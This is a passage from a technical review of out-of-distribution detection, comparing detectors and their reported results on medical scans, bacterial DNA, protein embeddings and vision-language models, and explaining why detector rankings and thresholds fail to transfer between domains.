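Vasiliuk and colleagues tested whether detectors can recognise the kinds of shift that occur in hospitals. A simple histogram of brightness had a lower average FPR95 than any existing detector they tried, but these averages combine very different cases.

The study used two convolutional 3D U-Nets. One outlines lung nodules on chest CT, and the other outlines a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve on brain MRI. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested them on seven real shifts (in scanner, patient population or body region) and six synthetic ones, such as image noise or movement by the patient. They compared these detectors, among others:

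- The histogram method counts how many voxels fall into each brightness range, reduces the counts with PCA and measures the distance to the nearest training scan.
- SVD summarises the U-Net's features by their singular values, which describe how strongly the features vary along their main directions, and again measures the distance to the nearest training scan. This was the best method designed for segmentation.
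- MOOD-1 trains separate networks to find image regions that someone has cut out and pasted elsewhere.
- G-ODIN changes the U-Net's output layer to get better confidence scores. This was the best general method.

The table shows FPR95 for the real shifts and two of the synthetic ones, along with the averages over all six CT and seven MRI tests.

| Shift | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 | G-ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
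| CT: head | 0% | 0% | 12% | 55% |
| CT: liver | 51% | 13% | 56% | 56% |
| CT: COVID-19 patients | 54% | 75% | 51% | 54% |
| CT: new scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 92% |
| MRI: malignant brain tumours | 0% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| MRI: healthy people | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| MRI: new scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| MRI: simulated movement | 0% | 58% | 73% | 93% |
| MRI: simulated local noise | 47% | 33% | 30% | 56% |
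| CT average | 43% | 42% | 36% | 67% |
| MRI average | 8% | 21% | 41% | 50% |

The histogram's lead comes entirely from MRI. MRI brightness depends on the scanner and its settings, while CT values have a fixed physical scale, so MRI shifts are probably easier to see in a histogram.

A hospital needs detectors to flag the scans that a model segments poorly, but on new scanners they did the opposite. The MRI model's average Dice score fell only from 92% to 89%, but three of the four detectors in the table flagged every scan. On CT, the Dice score fell from 50% to 18%, yet every detector in the study accepted at least 73% of the scans.

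Some of the tests were also easy for reasons unrelated to image features. The volume of the outlined tumour alone was enough to detect all the healthy people and 99% of the patients with malignant brain tumours. The correct output for a healthy person is an empty outline, and Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that rejecting it should arguably count as an error.

Synthetic tests can also favour a particular detector. MOOD-1 did best on local noise in both CT and MRI because its training task resembles how the researchers inserted the noise. No process in a real scanner produces that kind of noise, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in clinical use.

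### Transformers that estimate how probable a scan is

A transformer can also model the familiar images themselves, separately from the network that does the medical task. Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised brain imaging 3D anomaly detection and segmentation with transformers*, and Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, use the same basic steps:

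1. An encoder compresses the scan into a small grid of vectors. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, so the scan becomes a grid of code numbers. During training, a decoder reconstructs the scan from these codes.
2. The software reads the grid in a fixed order, which turns it into a sequence s_1, s_2, ….
3. A transformer learns to predict each code from the codes before it, as a language model predicts the next token.
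4. The score is the log-likelihood, log p(s) = Σ_i log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_(i−1)), and a low value is suspect.

Compression makes the method computationally practical. Graham and colleagues reduced head scans with more than 6 million voxels to 1,573 codes, each with 256 possible values. Familiar scans had an average log-likelihood of −5,803, so the transformer gave each code a typical probability of about 1 in 40 (assuming natural logarithms). CT scans of the liver averaged −11,116, or about 1 in 1,200 per code. Uniform guessing would give each code a probability of 1 in 256, so the transformer predicted the liver scans worse than chance, and a detector can use this low likelihood to flag them as unfamiliar.

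Compressing images may also make a transformer's likelihood more useful for detecting unfamiliar ones. Graham and colleagues trained one transformer on the pixels of small clothing photographs, and it rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing. Another transformer, trained on compressed codes, rated clothing as more probable. Fine texture can dominate a likelihood computed from pixels, and the codes omit some of that texture.

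The head scan detector was meant to protect a model that outlines bleeding in the brain. Graham and colleagues trained it on 687 head CT scans of patients with bleeding and tested it on 47 scans from another source, 705 corrupted copies of those scans, and CT and MRI scans of other kinds. It perfectly separated the head CT scans from all ten other kinds, including head MRI scans. It also reached an AUROC of 100% on scans with the skull removed, a changed background or greatly reduced brightness. It failed on mild noise (49%) and, because a head is nearly symmetrical, on scans with left and right swapped (55%). A swap may not harm the outline, but it could put the bleeding on the wrong side in a report.

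The segmentation models' own confidence was unreliable in some of the cases that the transformer detected. Graham and colleagues tested a single U-Net, an ensemble of five and a version with dropout. When they reduced the brightness, all three tended to assign higher confidence to false detections than to real bleeding. On noise and flipped scans, however, confidence separated true from false detections well. Most scans with many false detections had a log-likelihood below −7,000 under the transformer. The two methods could therefore be combined, using the transformer to reject very unusual scans and the segmentation model's confidence to assess detections in the rest.

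Using the task model's features takes less computation because the network already produces them. The density model requires training two more networks, but it can be used with several task models and can keep information that a task model discards. It also gives a probability for each position in the grid, which shows where the problem is in the scan. But its training is unrelated to the task, so it may reject scans that the task model could handle.

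The two studies also define familiar data differently. Graham and colleagues included scans with bleeding because their segmentation model was meant to work on them. Pinaya and colleagues wanted to find disease, so they trained on brain MRI scans from volunteers with few lesions. They then compared 60 people who had multiple sclerosis to 60 people who had few lesions and no hospital record. The log-likelihood alone had an AUROC of only 69.8%.

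Adding up the log-probabilities of all the codes can hide small lesions. Across Graham and colleagues' familiar scans, the total log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 256. A lesion that lowered the log-probability of 10 codes by 5 each would reduce the total by 50, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Pinaya and colleagues therefore also located the lesions. They replaced improbable codes with ones to which the transformer assigned a higher probability, decoded the result into a "healed" scan and compared it with the original. Adding the total size of the differences to the log-likelihood raised AUROC to 86.6%. The order of the codes matters because the transformer predicts each code only from those before it. In a test on head CT images with artificial shapes pasted in, averaging across eight transformers that processed the grid in different orders raised the best possible Dice score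 from 77% to 90%.

A transformer can learn to treat lesions as normal if its training data contains them. Before training, Pinaya and colleagues painted over small bright spots in the volunteers' scans. When they skipped this step, the best possible Dice score for multiple sclerosis lesions in a two-dimensional test fell from 38% to 26%. Graham and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model assigned the lowest likelihoods in its training data to scans with real defects, such as a missing top of the head. Those defects were rare, while small bright spots are common, which may explain the difference.

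### Lesions in maps of frozen features

Newer backbones may make it possible to locate lesions without training a density model. *ProX-MAD* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the patch features of frozen vision transformers, including CLIP and three generations of DINO. It used PCA to reduce each patch's features to three numbers and displayed these as red, green and blue, so patches with similar features have similar colours.

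On brain MRI and liver CT, lesions appeared in a distinct colour. On retinal scans from the RESC dataset, the colours followed the layers of the retina, and the swollen areas did not stand out. DINO's maps were clearer than CLIP's, and the oldest DINO model had the sharpest boundaries because it used smaller patches (8 by 8 pixels).

These maps show only a few images and three directions of the feature space. A lesion that is invisible in them may still be detectable in another direction. The main method in *ProX-MAD* learns a small set of vectors that represent normal and abnormal patches, and doesn't rely on the maps. It requires up to four labelled images of each kind per dataset. With four of each, its AUROC on RESC was 91.8%, almost the same as the 92.6% on liver CT. On a second retinal dataset it reached 99.3%.

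Oh and colleagues also tested a detector that compares each patch with stored patches from four normal images, without any abnormal examples. Its average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) was 82.2% for whole images, averaged over six datasets, and 42.8% for individual pixels, averaged over the three datasets that include lesion outlines. The full method reached 92.3% and 84.8%. The image figures are less impressive than they seem because most test images in some datasets were abnormal, so random scores would average about 65%. Four images also cover little of the normal variation between patients, so this detector's weak results don't show that frozen features are unsuitable when hundreds of familiar scans are available.

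The full method's AUROC was lowest on microscope images of lymph node tissue, where it had to detect spreading breast cancer. With four labelled images of each kind, the AUROC was 77.1%. Near-OOD tissue was also difficult for the vision-language detectors described earlier. A backbone pretrained on pathology images might do better, but Oh and colleagues did not test one.

Researchers tested all of these detectors on scans or images they had already collected, often with far more OOD cases than a clinic would see. In a prospective test, a hospital would run the detector on every scan as it arrives and have a radiologist check the outlines of both flagged and accepted scans. This would show how many alarms are real and how many failures the detector misses.

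## Biological sequences, cells and species

In biology, an unfamiliar input may be the most valuable one in the dataset, whereas an unfamiliar hospital scan is usually a problem, and someone should check it before relying on the model's outline. A DNA sequence that matches no known bacterium could come from an undiscovered one, which a microbiologist would want to study. It could also be contamination from the patient's DNA, and a detector that measures only unfamiliarity can't distinguish the two.

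A new bacterium may be closely or only very distantly related to familiar ones, and researchers can estimate this distance by comparing genomes. This gives the division between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs a measurable basis, which photograph datasets often lack.

The bacterial DNA studies below test whether a detector finds unfamiliar sequences. The protein studies only measure distances between feature vectors, so their evidence is indirect.

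### Bacteria discovered after the cutoff

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a benchmark that splits bacteria by year of discovery. The in-distribution data are ten classes discovered before 2011. Sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 are for choosing a detector's settings, and another sixty, discovered after 2016, are the OOD test data. The researchers cut the genomes into sequences of 250 letters (A, C, G and T), a typical length for sequencing machines. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences in practice belong to unknown bacteria.

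They first trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, and treated sequences with a low log-likelihood as suspect. The AUROC was only 62.6%. The log-likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC content, the share of its letters that are G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, but related bacteria tend to have similar values, so it is a poor guide to whether a bacterium is new.

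Suppose a model gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. A sequence of 250 letters then has a log-likelihood of about −331 if its GC content is 70%, and −362 if it is 40%. If the model gives each letter in a ten-letter pattern typical of a familiar bacterium a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the log-likelihood rises by only about 10, much less than the difference of about 30 due to GC content.

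The likelihood ratio removes this background by subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The second model, p₀, has the same architecture but is trained on sequences with random errors, typically in 10% to 20% of the letters. The errors destroy most longer patterns but largely preserve the letter frequencies. In the example, GC content would affect both models about equally, so the difference of 31 would mostly cancel and the 10 from the pattern would remain. Ren's group later applied the same idea to feature vectors in the relative Mahalanobis distance.

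The ratio raised AUROC to 75.5%. Most of the other methods in the comparison used convolutional networks. The softmax score reached 63.4%, and averaging the predictions of 20 networks reached 69.5%. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 52.5%, although it had reached 94.2% when the familiar data were photographs of clothing and the OOD data were handwritten digits. Ren, Liu and colleagues suggest that it did worse on bacteria because the familiar and new bacteria are mixed together on the same branches of the evolutionary tree, while clothing and digits are very different.

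New classes of bacteria were easier to detect when they were more distantly related to the familiar ones. The researchers estimated the genetic distance from each new class to its nearest familiar class by comparing how often short combinations of letters occur in their genomes. This distance had a correlation of 0.57 with the likelihood ratio's AUROC, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in AUROC between classes (0.57² ≈ 0.32). For the 20 averaged networks, the correlation was only 0.28. An average AUROC can therefore hide large differences between close and distant relatives.

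### A transformer on the same benchmark

Fort and colleagues also tested a transformer on this benchmark. They used a small BERT model with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. They pretrained it to fill in hidden letters, and it got 48% of them right, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then averaged the vectors over all positions and fine-tuned the model to distinguish the ten familiar classes.

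The pretraining data also included the benchmark's unlabelled validation sequences, some of which come from the bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The model was therefore pretrained on some out-of-distribution bacteria, though not those in the test set.

The next table compares AUROC in this study with AUROC at the end of training, as reported by Ren and colleagues in their 2021 paper on the relative distance.

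| Network and score | Fort and colleagues | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, maximum softmax | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Convolutional, Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 53.1% |
| Convolutional, relative Mahalanobis | not reported | 69.0% |
| BERT, maximum softmax | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| BERT, Mahalanobis | 77.5% | 55.9% |
| BERT, relative Mahalanobis | not reported | 72.0% |

Fort and colleagues describe their result as an improvement from 66% to 77%. The 66% comes from the softmax score with a single convolutional network. The best earlier method, the likelihood ratio, had reached 75.5%, so the improvement over it was only about 2 percentage points.

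The 77.5% AUROC also depends on when training stops. Fort and colleagues chose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for each score using validation data that included OOD classes. The figure matches the early peak that Ren and colleagues observed before the Mahalanobis distance got worse. At that peak, the model classified 84.0% of the familiar test sequences correctly, while Fort and colleagues report 89.8% accuracy with the same AUROC. Their accuracy and AUROC probably come from different checkpoints. If so, an engineer who wanted both would have to store two versions of the model.

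At the end of training, the transformer outperformed the convolutional network by 5.5 points with the softmax score and 3 points with the relative distance. Only the transformer was pretrained, so the comparison can't show how much of this advantage comes from its architecture.

These detectors still make many errors. Fort and colleagues treat OOD sequences as positive, so their FPR95 of 68.2% means that a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar sequences also flags 68.2% of familiar ones. From a sample of 700 unfamiliar and 300 familiar sequences, the detector would accept about 35 unfamiliar and 95 familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar sequences would fall from 70% to about 27%, but most of the familiar sequences would be lost.

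Outlier exposure improved detection considerably. When Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the fine-tuned features with one example from each of the 60 test classes, AUROC rose to between 82% and 84%. With 100 examples per class, it reached 88.5%. These examples came from the same classes as the OOD test sequences, so the result applies to recognising a recently discovered bacterium again, not to detecting an undiscovered one, for which nobody can supply examples.

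Newer genomic models could have better features. According to the review *Recent advances in deep learning and language models for studying the microbiome* (2024), DNABERT-2, a transformer for DNA, was trained on genomes from many species, including bacteria and fungi, and is used for tasks such as classifying microbes. But classifying known species is a different task from detecting unknown ones. The pretraining data may also include bacteria discovered after 2016, so this benchmark might no longer contain anything new to the model. A fair test would use bacteria discovered after the pretraining data was collected.

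Combining scores from several sequences could also help. If a detector's errors on different sequences from one bacterium were independent, averaging ten scores would raise an AUROC of 77.5% to about 99%, assuming normally distributed scores. The errors are probably not independent, because all the sequences from a close relative of a known species may resemble the training data. The laboratory would also have to know which sequences belong together. *DNABERT-S* (2024) addresses this second problem with embeddings designed to tell species apart.

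The evidence that transformers detect new bacteria comes from a small BERT model and one benchmark, and the best result required OOD data to choose the checkpoint.

### One vector for a whole protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. Protein language models learn from large collections of these chains, much as text models learn from sentences. ProtT5, a transformer of this kind, computes a vector h_i of 1,024 numbers for every residue i. For a protein with L residues, the usual summary is the average:

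z = (1/L) Σ_i h_i

The average of the residue vectors has the same number of dimensions for every protein, so researchers can compare proteins of different lengths. It ignores the order of the vectors, but each vector reflects its residue's surroundings because attention has combined information from the whole chain.

Averaging causes problems for proteins with several domains (parts that fold independently), and as many as 80% of proteins may have more than one. Suppose a domain of 100 residues has an average vector of (1, 0), a second domain of 300 residues has (0, 1), and joining them leaves these vectors unchanged. The whole protein's vector is then (0.25, 0.75), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the longer domain but only 0.32 with the shorter one, even though the protein contains both.

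A detector that uses the average could therefore miss a short unfamiliar part. If 20 residues in a protein of 400 are unusual, they contribute only 5% of the average. Small lesions in a large CT crop may have been difficult for RF-Deep for the same reason.

### Nearest neighbours among distant relatives

Proteins with a common ancestor often keep a similar structure after their sequences have become very different. In *Nearest neighbor search on embeddings rapidly identifies distant protein relations*, Schütze, Heinzinger and colleagues (2022) tested whether protein vectors can identify such relatives, which is a search task rather than OOD detection.

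They used 14,433 single domains from CATH, a database that groups domains by structure and ancestry, and removed similar sequences until the remaining pairs shared less than about 20% of their residues. For each query, they found the domain with the highest cosine similarity and checked whether it belonged to the same family. The table gives the share of correct results, with every family weighted equally in the first column and every query weighted equally in the second.

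| Method | Equal weight per family | Equal weight per query |
|---|---|---|
| ProtT5 | 57.5% | 70.9% |
| ESM1b (transformer) | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| MMseqs2 (sequence alignment) | 34.5% | 40.3% |
| ProtBert (transformer) | 12.7% | 21.0% |
| Amino acid frequencies only | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| ProtT5 and MMseqs2 combined | 62.0% | 73.0% |

ProtT5 found many related proteins that sequence alignment missed. ProtBert did much worse than alignment, so using a transformer isn't enough to outperform it. The models differ in size, training data and training method, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap.

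Schütze and colleagues found the opposite order on 313,518 full-length proteins, where sequence alignment did better than ProtT5. Alignment listed 52% of the relatives before its first incorrect result, and ProtT5 listed 36.7%. Both methods found about the same share in their first 300 results (67% and 68%), so ProtT5 retrieved about as many relatives but ranked them less accurately. Alignment can match a single domain inside a long protein, while ProtT5's averaged vector mixes all the domains together.

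Success in this search doesn't show that distance can detect new protein families. Every query in the CATH test had at least one relative in the database. An OOD detector has to recognise when an input has no relatives there, and it normally applies the same distance threshold to every input. Suppose members of family A are 2 apart and their nearest outsiders are 4 away, while members of family B are 6 apart and their nearest outsiders are 9 away. Each member's nearest neighbour is in its own family, but a threshold of 5 would accept A's outsiders and reject B's members.

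The database could be used to test directly how well the distance to the nearest neighbour identifies proteins from unfamiliar families. It contains 3,559 domains that are the only members of their families, and Schütze and colleagues did not use these domains as queries. Researchers could compare their nearest-neighbour distances with those of domains that have relatives, and calculate an AUROC.

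In the study's observation closest to OOD detection, ProtT5 clearly separated real proteins from reversed or shuffled sequences. These sequences are an easy case because evolution did not produce them.

### Newly evolved proteins in ESM-2's feature space

Some natural proteins also have no known relatives. De novo proteins, for example, arise from DNA that did not previously code for a protein. *Sequence, Structure, and Functional Space of Drosophila De Novo Proteins* (Middendorf, Iyengar and Eicholt, 2024) examines 2,510 probable de novo proteins from fruit flies.

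They compared these de novo proteins with 2,235 conserved ones, which evolution has preserved over long periods, and with random sequences. The conserved proteins had the same distribution of lengths as the de novo proteins, so length can't explain the differences between the two groups. One set of random sequences matched the de novo proteins in length and amino acid frequencies, and another matched the conserved proteins. ESM-2, a protein transformer with 650 million parameters, turned each sequence into a vector of 1,280 numbers. The researchers then added up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in each pair of vectors.

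In ESM-2's feature space, de novo proteins were generally closer to random sequences than to conserved proteins. They were closer even to random versions of conserved proteins than to the conserved proteins themselves, so amino acid frequencies alone don't explain the pattern. The features seem to reflect properties that conserved proteins have and most de novo proteins lack.

This suggests that a detector fitted on conserved proteins might flag many de novo proteins, but Middendorf and colleagues did not test one. Their very small p-values don't measure how well a detector would separate the two groups. The comparison between de novo and conserved proteins includes about 5.6 million pairs, so even a slight difference between heavily overlapping groups could produce a tiny p-value. The pairs also aren't independent, because each protein appears in thousands of them.

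Some de novo proteins may lie closer than others to conserved proteins. The researchers predicted structures for 1,468 de novo proteins and found 42 that resembled a known type of domain. These 42 had a median distance of 42.9 to their nearest conserved protein, while the median distance between all de novo proteins and conserved proteins was 91.1. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a protein's nearest neighbour is closer than a typical one. A fairer comparison would use nearest-neighbour distances for both groups.

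The similarity of de novo proteins to random sequences is a practical problem for biologists searching for new proteins. Some de novo proteins are functional and even essential to the organism, while a random sequence may do nothing. If both lie in the same region of feature space, a detector could flag them as unfamiliar without showing which are worth testing.

### Structural and functional similarity

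A third protein study seems to contradict ProtT5's success in finding relatives. Prabakaran and Bromberg (2025), in *Functional profiling of the sequence stockpile*, conclude that distances between protein vectors don't capture functional similarity well. They collected 11,444 proteins from environmental samples, each with less than 30% sequence identity to any protein in a large reference database. Of about 65 million possible pairs, 309,549 had predicted structures similar enough to align.

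They labelled 6,219 of these pairs as siblings, meaning that the two proteins probably have the same function. To be labelled, a pair's predicted structures had to score at least 0.7 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and a separate neural network had to give its genes a functional similarity of at least 0.98. On enzymes with known functions, 88% of the pairs labelled this way did share a function, but the method found only 2.4% of all the pairs that did. The unlabelled pairs therefore probably include some that share a function.

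Prabakaran and Bromberg relied mainly on two measures. The first is the average similarity of siblings minus the average similarity of other pairs, with the difference multiplied by recall (the share of siblings found). The second is a method's highest recall when it labels less than half of all pairs as siblings. Neither ESM-2 nor ProtT5 did better than random on these measures. Yet their AUROC values for separating siblings from other pairs were 70% and 71%, the highest in the study's main comparison, although some of the other methods covered only part of the proteins.

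The first measure depends on the scale of the similarity score. One of the study's similarity scores is 0.5/(0.5 + d), where d is the Euclidean distance. If all sibling pairs were 9.5 apart and all other pairs were 12 apart, their similarities would be 0.05 and 0.04. The difference would be only 0.01, even though AUROC would be 100%. According to the study, this measure is comparable only between methods with similar score distributions.

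The second measure is harder to reconcile with AUROC. If the scores are bell-shaped and the AUROC is 70%, labelling the closer half of the pairs as siblings should find about 64% of the true siblings, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the AUROC doesn't show that the vectors capture function either. All siblings have a structural similarity of at least 0.7, while 57% of the other pairs fall below that value. A score based only on whether a pair reached 0.7 would have an AUROC of about 78%, so the results for ESM-2 and ProtT5 could come entirely from structural similarity.

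This largely resolves the apparent contradiction with Schütze and colleagues, who counted a result as correct if two domains belonged to the same family in a database organised by structure and ancestry. Prabakaran and Bromberg compared only pairs similar enough to align, and counted 130,449 pairs with highly similar structures as non-siblings. Vectors that represent structure well would do well on the first test and poorly on the second. The first test also required only the nearest neighbour to be correct, while the second compared distances across all families.

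These results mean that an engineer building an OOD detector has to specify which kind of novelty it should detect. A protein with a familiar structure and a new function may lie close to known proteins in feature space, so a distance-based detector could accept it. A protein with an unfamiliar structure seems easier to detect, but none of the three protein studies measured how reliably a detector would find one.

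### New cell types and species

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and transformers such as scGPT and Geneformer can turn these measurements into feature vectors. To simulate the discovery of a new cell type, researchers can leave one type out of the training data and test whether a detector flags it. The difficulty depends on which type they leave out. If the training data include several types of immune cell, another immune cell is a near-OOD input, while a neuron may be far-OOD.

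As with RF-Deep's scans, the familiar and unfamiliar cells should come from the same source, so that the detector can't rely on differences between laboratories. Cells change gradually as they develop, so a flagged cell may be at a stage between two known types.

For photographs of animals and plants, classification into species, genera and families provides a scale of novelty. A detector could report that an insect probably belongs to a known genus but not to any known species in it, which would be more useful to a biologist than only flagging the image as out-of-distribution. However, evolutionary distance doesn't always match visual difference. Experts can distinguish some closely related insects only by dissection or DNA, and even a perfect image detector would miss a new species of this kind because the photograph doesn't show the features that distinguish it.

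## Why a detector that works in one domain fails in another

On a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance easily separated clothing from handwritten digits but did barely better than chance on new bacteria. A detector consists of a scoring method, a threshold and sometimes a boundary learned from outliers. Researchers use a benchmark to choose all of these. When the domain changes, the best scoring method may become one of the worst, the threshold may produce many more false alarms, and a learned boundary may rely on a detail that is irrelevant in the new data. The benchmark may also count inputs that the model handles well as unfamiliar.

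*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found that none was consistently the best.

### The order of methods on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with 24 post-hoc detectors and 14 medical datasets. They built three benchmarks, each around one classifier:

- A ResNet-50 sorts small crops of stained tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The near-OOD crops show other cancers, some of them from dogs.
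- A ResNet-18 recognises the instrument in images from gallbladder operations, with six instruments and a "no instrument" class. The near-OOD images show other instruments or other operations.
- An R(2+1)D network, originally designed for video, tells Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition on brain MRI. The near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or are CT scans.

All three networks are convolutional. The researchers pretrained them on photographs or videos and then fine-tuned all their weights. The table shows each detector's AUROC for near-OOD inputs next to its result on OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, which uses a ResNet-50. SCALE rescales the features before it computes the energy score.

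| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Medical average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted sum over layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
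| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% | 77.0% |
| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| Maximum softmax | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 76.4% |

Detectors that do well on medical images tend to do poorly on ImageNet. The five that led on medical images were all among the last six on ImageNet, and the rank correlation between the medical and ImageNet averages across all 24 detectors is −0.47. SCALE led on ImageNet but does worse than guessing on surgical images.

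On medical images, scores that use only features beat scores that use only the model's outputs by 10 percentage points on tissue, 21 on surgery and 40 on brain scans. But about half of the lead on tissue comes from the weighted sum over layers, whose weights the researchers fitted with OOD examples. Without it, the feature-based scores average 60.9% on tissue, compared with 55.8% for the output-based ones.

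The weighted sum also seems to respond mainly to covariate shift. It separated the tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution all changed, but did much worse on a different human cancer from the same institution and scanner, where only the content changed.

Output-based scores failed on surgical images because the classifier was more confident on some unfamiliar instruments than on familiar ones. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar images as graspers, but 94% when it gave that label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The output-based scores therefore had an average AUROC of only 33.7% on the pig images.

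Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images produce more compact feature clouds because they vary less and belong to fewer classes. Pixel brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.15 in the tissue and surgical images and 0.23 in ImageNet. They present this explanation as a starting point for research and didn't test it.

The number of classes can explain at least one of the reversals. The two covariance matrices in the relative Mahalanobis distance differ only by the scatter between the class means, which span at most C − 1 directions for C classes. Contributions from all other directions cancel, so the score can use up to 999 directions on ImageNet but only one on the brain scans, which have two classes. The plain Mahalanobis distance keeps all directions, and it reached 96.2% on the brain scans, compared with 71.7% for the relative distance.

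The ImageNet column describes a single network, so it doesn't show that output-based scores work better on natural images in general. Across the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested, which include many transformers, ViM and the plain Mahalanobis distance did better on average than the energy score. The backbone, like the domain, can therefore change how the methods rank, and the medical benchmarks include no transformers.

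### Level and sharpness in vision-language models

Researchers can separate the effect of the domain from that of the backbone by keeping the backbone fixed and changing only the familiar data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* with CLIP and a base-size vision transformer. They tested seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets, including birds, satellite images and line drawings. For most of them, the OOD images came from the same five photograph collections.

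The table shows FPR95 for five of the detectors. Here, the maximum logit is the highest cosine similarity between the image and any class sentence. NegLabel adds words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, as descriptions of unfamiliar things. The averages exclude one texture dataset because the OOD images included some of the same textures.

| Familiar data | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
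|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75% | 97% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 2% | 21% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 61% | 22% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| Paintings | 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 78% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 33% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 51.3% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

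All seven detectors had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average but did no better than guessing on ImageNet (guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%).

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two properties of an image's similarities to the class sentences. Level is the highest similarity, and sharpness is the highest similarity minus the average. Suppose there are three classes and three images:

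- Image A has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, so its level is 0.30 and its sharpness 0.067.
- Image B has similarities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Its level is only 0.20, but its sharpness is the same as A's.
- Image C has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.29. Its level is the same as A's, but its sharpness is only 0.007.

The maximum logit can't distinguish A from C. MCM can't distinguish A from B, because it depends only on the differences between similarities. If the temperature T is large compared with the range of the similarities, MCM over K classes is approximately

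1/K + (max_c ℓ_c − mean_c ℓ_c)/(K·T)

where ℓ_c is the similarity to class c. With T = 1, the formula gives image A a score of 0.3556, and the exact value is 0.3559. The energy score goes to the other extreme. It depends almost entirely on the average similarity, so it rates C as the most familiar of the three.

The familiar data determine whether level or sharpness is more useful. A familiar ImageNet photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class sentences much better than the rest, so sharpness helps. When the familiar classes are bird species, a photograph of a bird matches most of the class sentences fairly well, so its level is high even if no species stands out. With satellite images, no class sentence matches much better than the others, and MCM fails on them.

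In tests on random subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew, probably because an unfamiliar image had more chances to match some sentence by accident.

NegLabel's performance depends on whether its extra words describe the out-of-distribution inputs. It selected nearly the same words for every domain, with an overlap of about 90%. With these words, its FPR95 was 13.1 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits.

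Some of the differences probably have more to do with the test than with the detector. Ordinary photographs are easy to distinguish from satellite images, so the Mahalanobis distance's 0% there is not very informative. Its failure on ImageNet may partly be an estimation problem. In a second ImageNet test in the same paper, where its FPR95 was 96.6%, the researchers fitted it on only 1,000 images, an average of one per class.

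The detectors' ranking also changed when the comparison was repeated with SigLIP2 and PE-Core, two other vision-language models. Among the five detectors that need neither extra words nor a fitted Gaussian, the best one depended on the model in 7 of 13 domains.

One remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard, combines any detector's score with level and sharpness. It converts each of the three scores to a percentile among familiar images and keeps the lowest. An image at the 60th percentile for the detector, the 70th for sharpness and the 3rd for level gets a score of 3%. On five benchmark tasks, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors shrank from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3, so the initial choice of detector mattered much less.

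The researchers had developed the guard on smaller versions of those tasks. When they applied it to MCM on the two other models without changing any settings, the averages improved again, but 5 of the 10 individual results got worse. A single misleading score can make a result worse because the guard always uses the lowest percentile.

### The same threshold on a new scanner

A detector can rank inputs as well as before and still become unusable because its threshold no longer fits. Suppose the scores of a hospital's familiar scans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of them. If the hospital buys a new scanner that raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags 26% of familiar scans, because a scan needs to be only 0.645 standard deviations above the new mean to be flagged.

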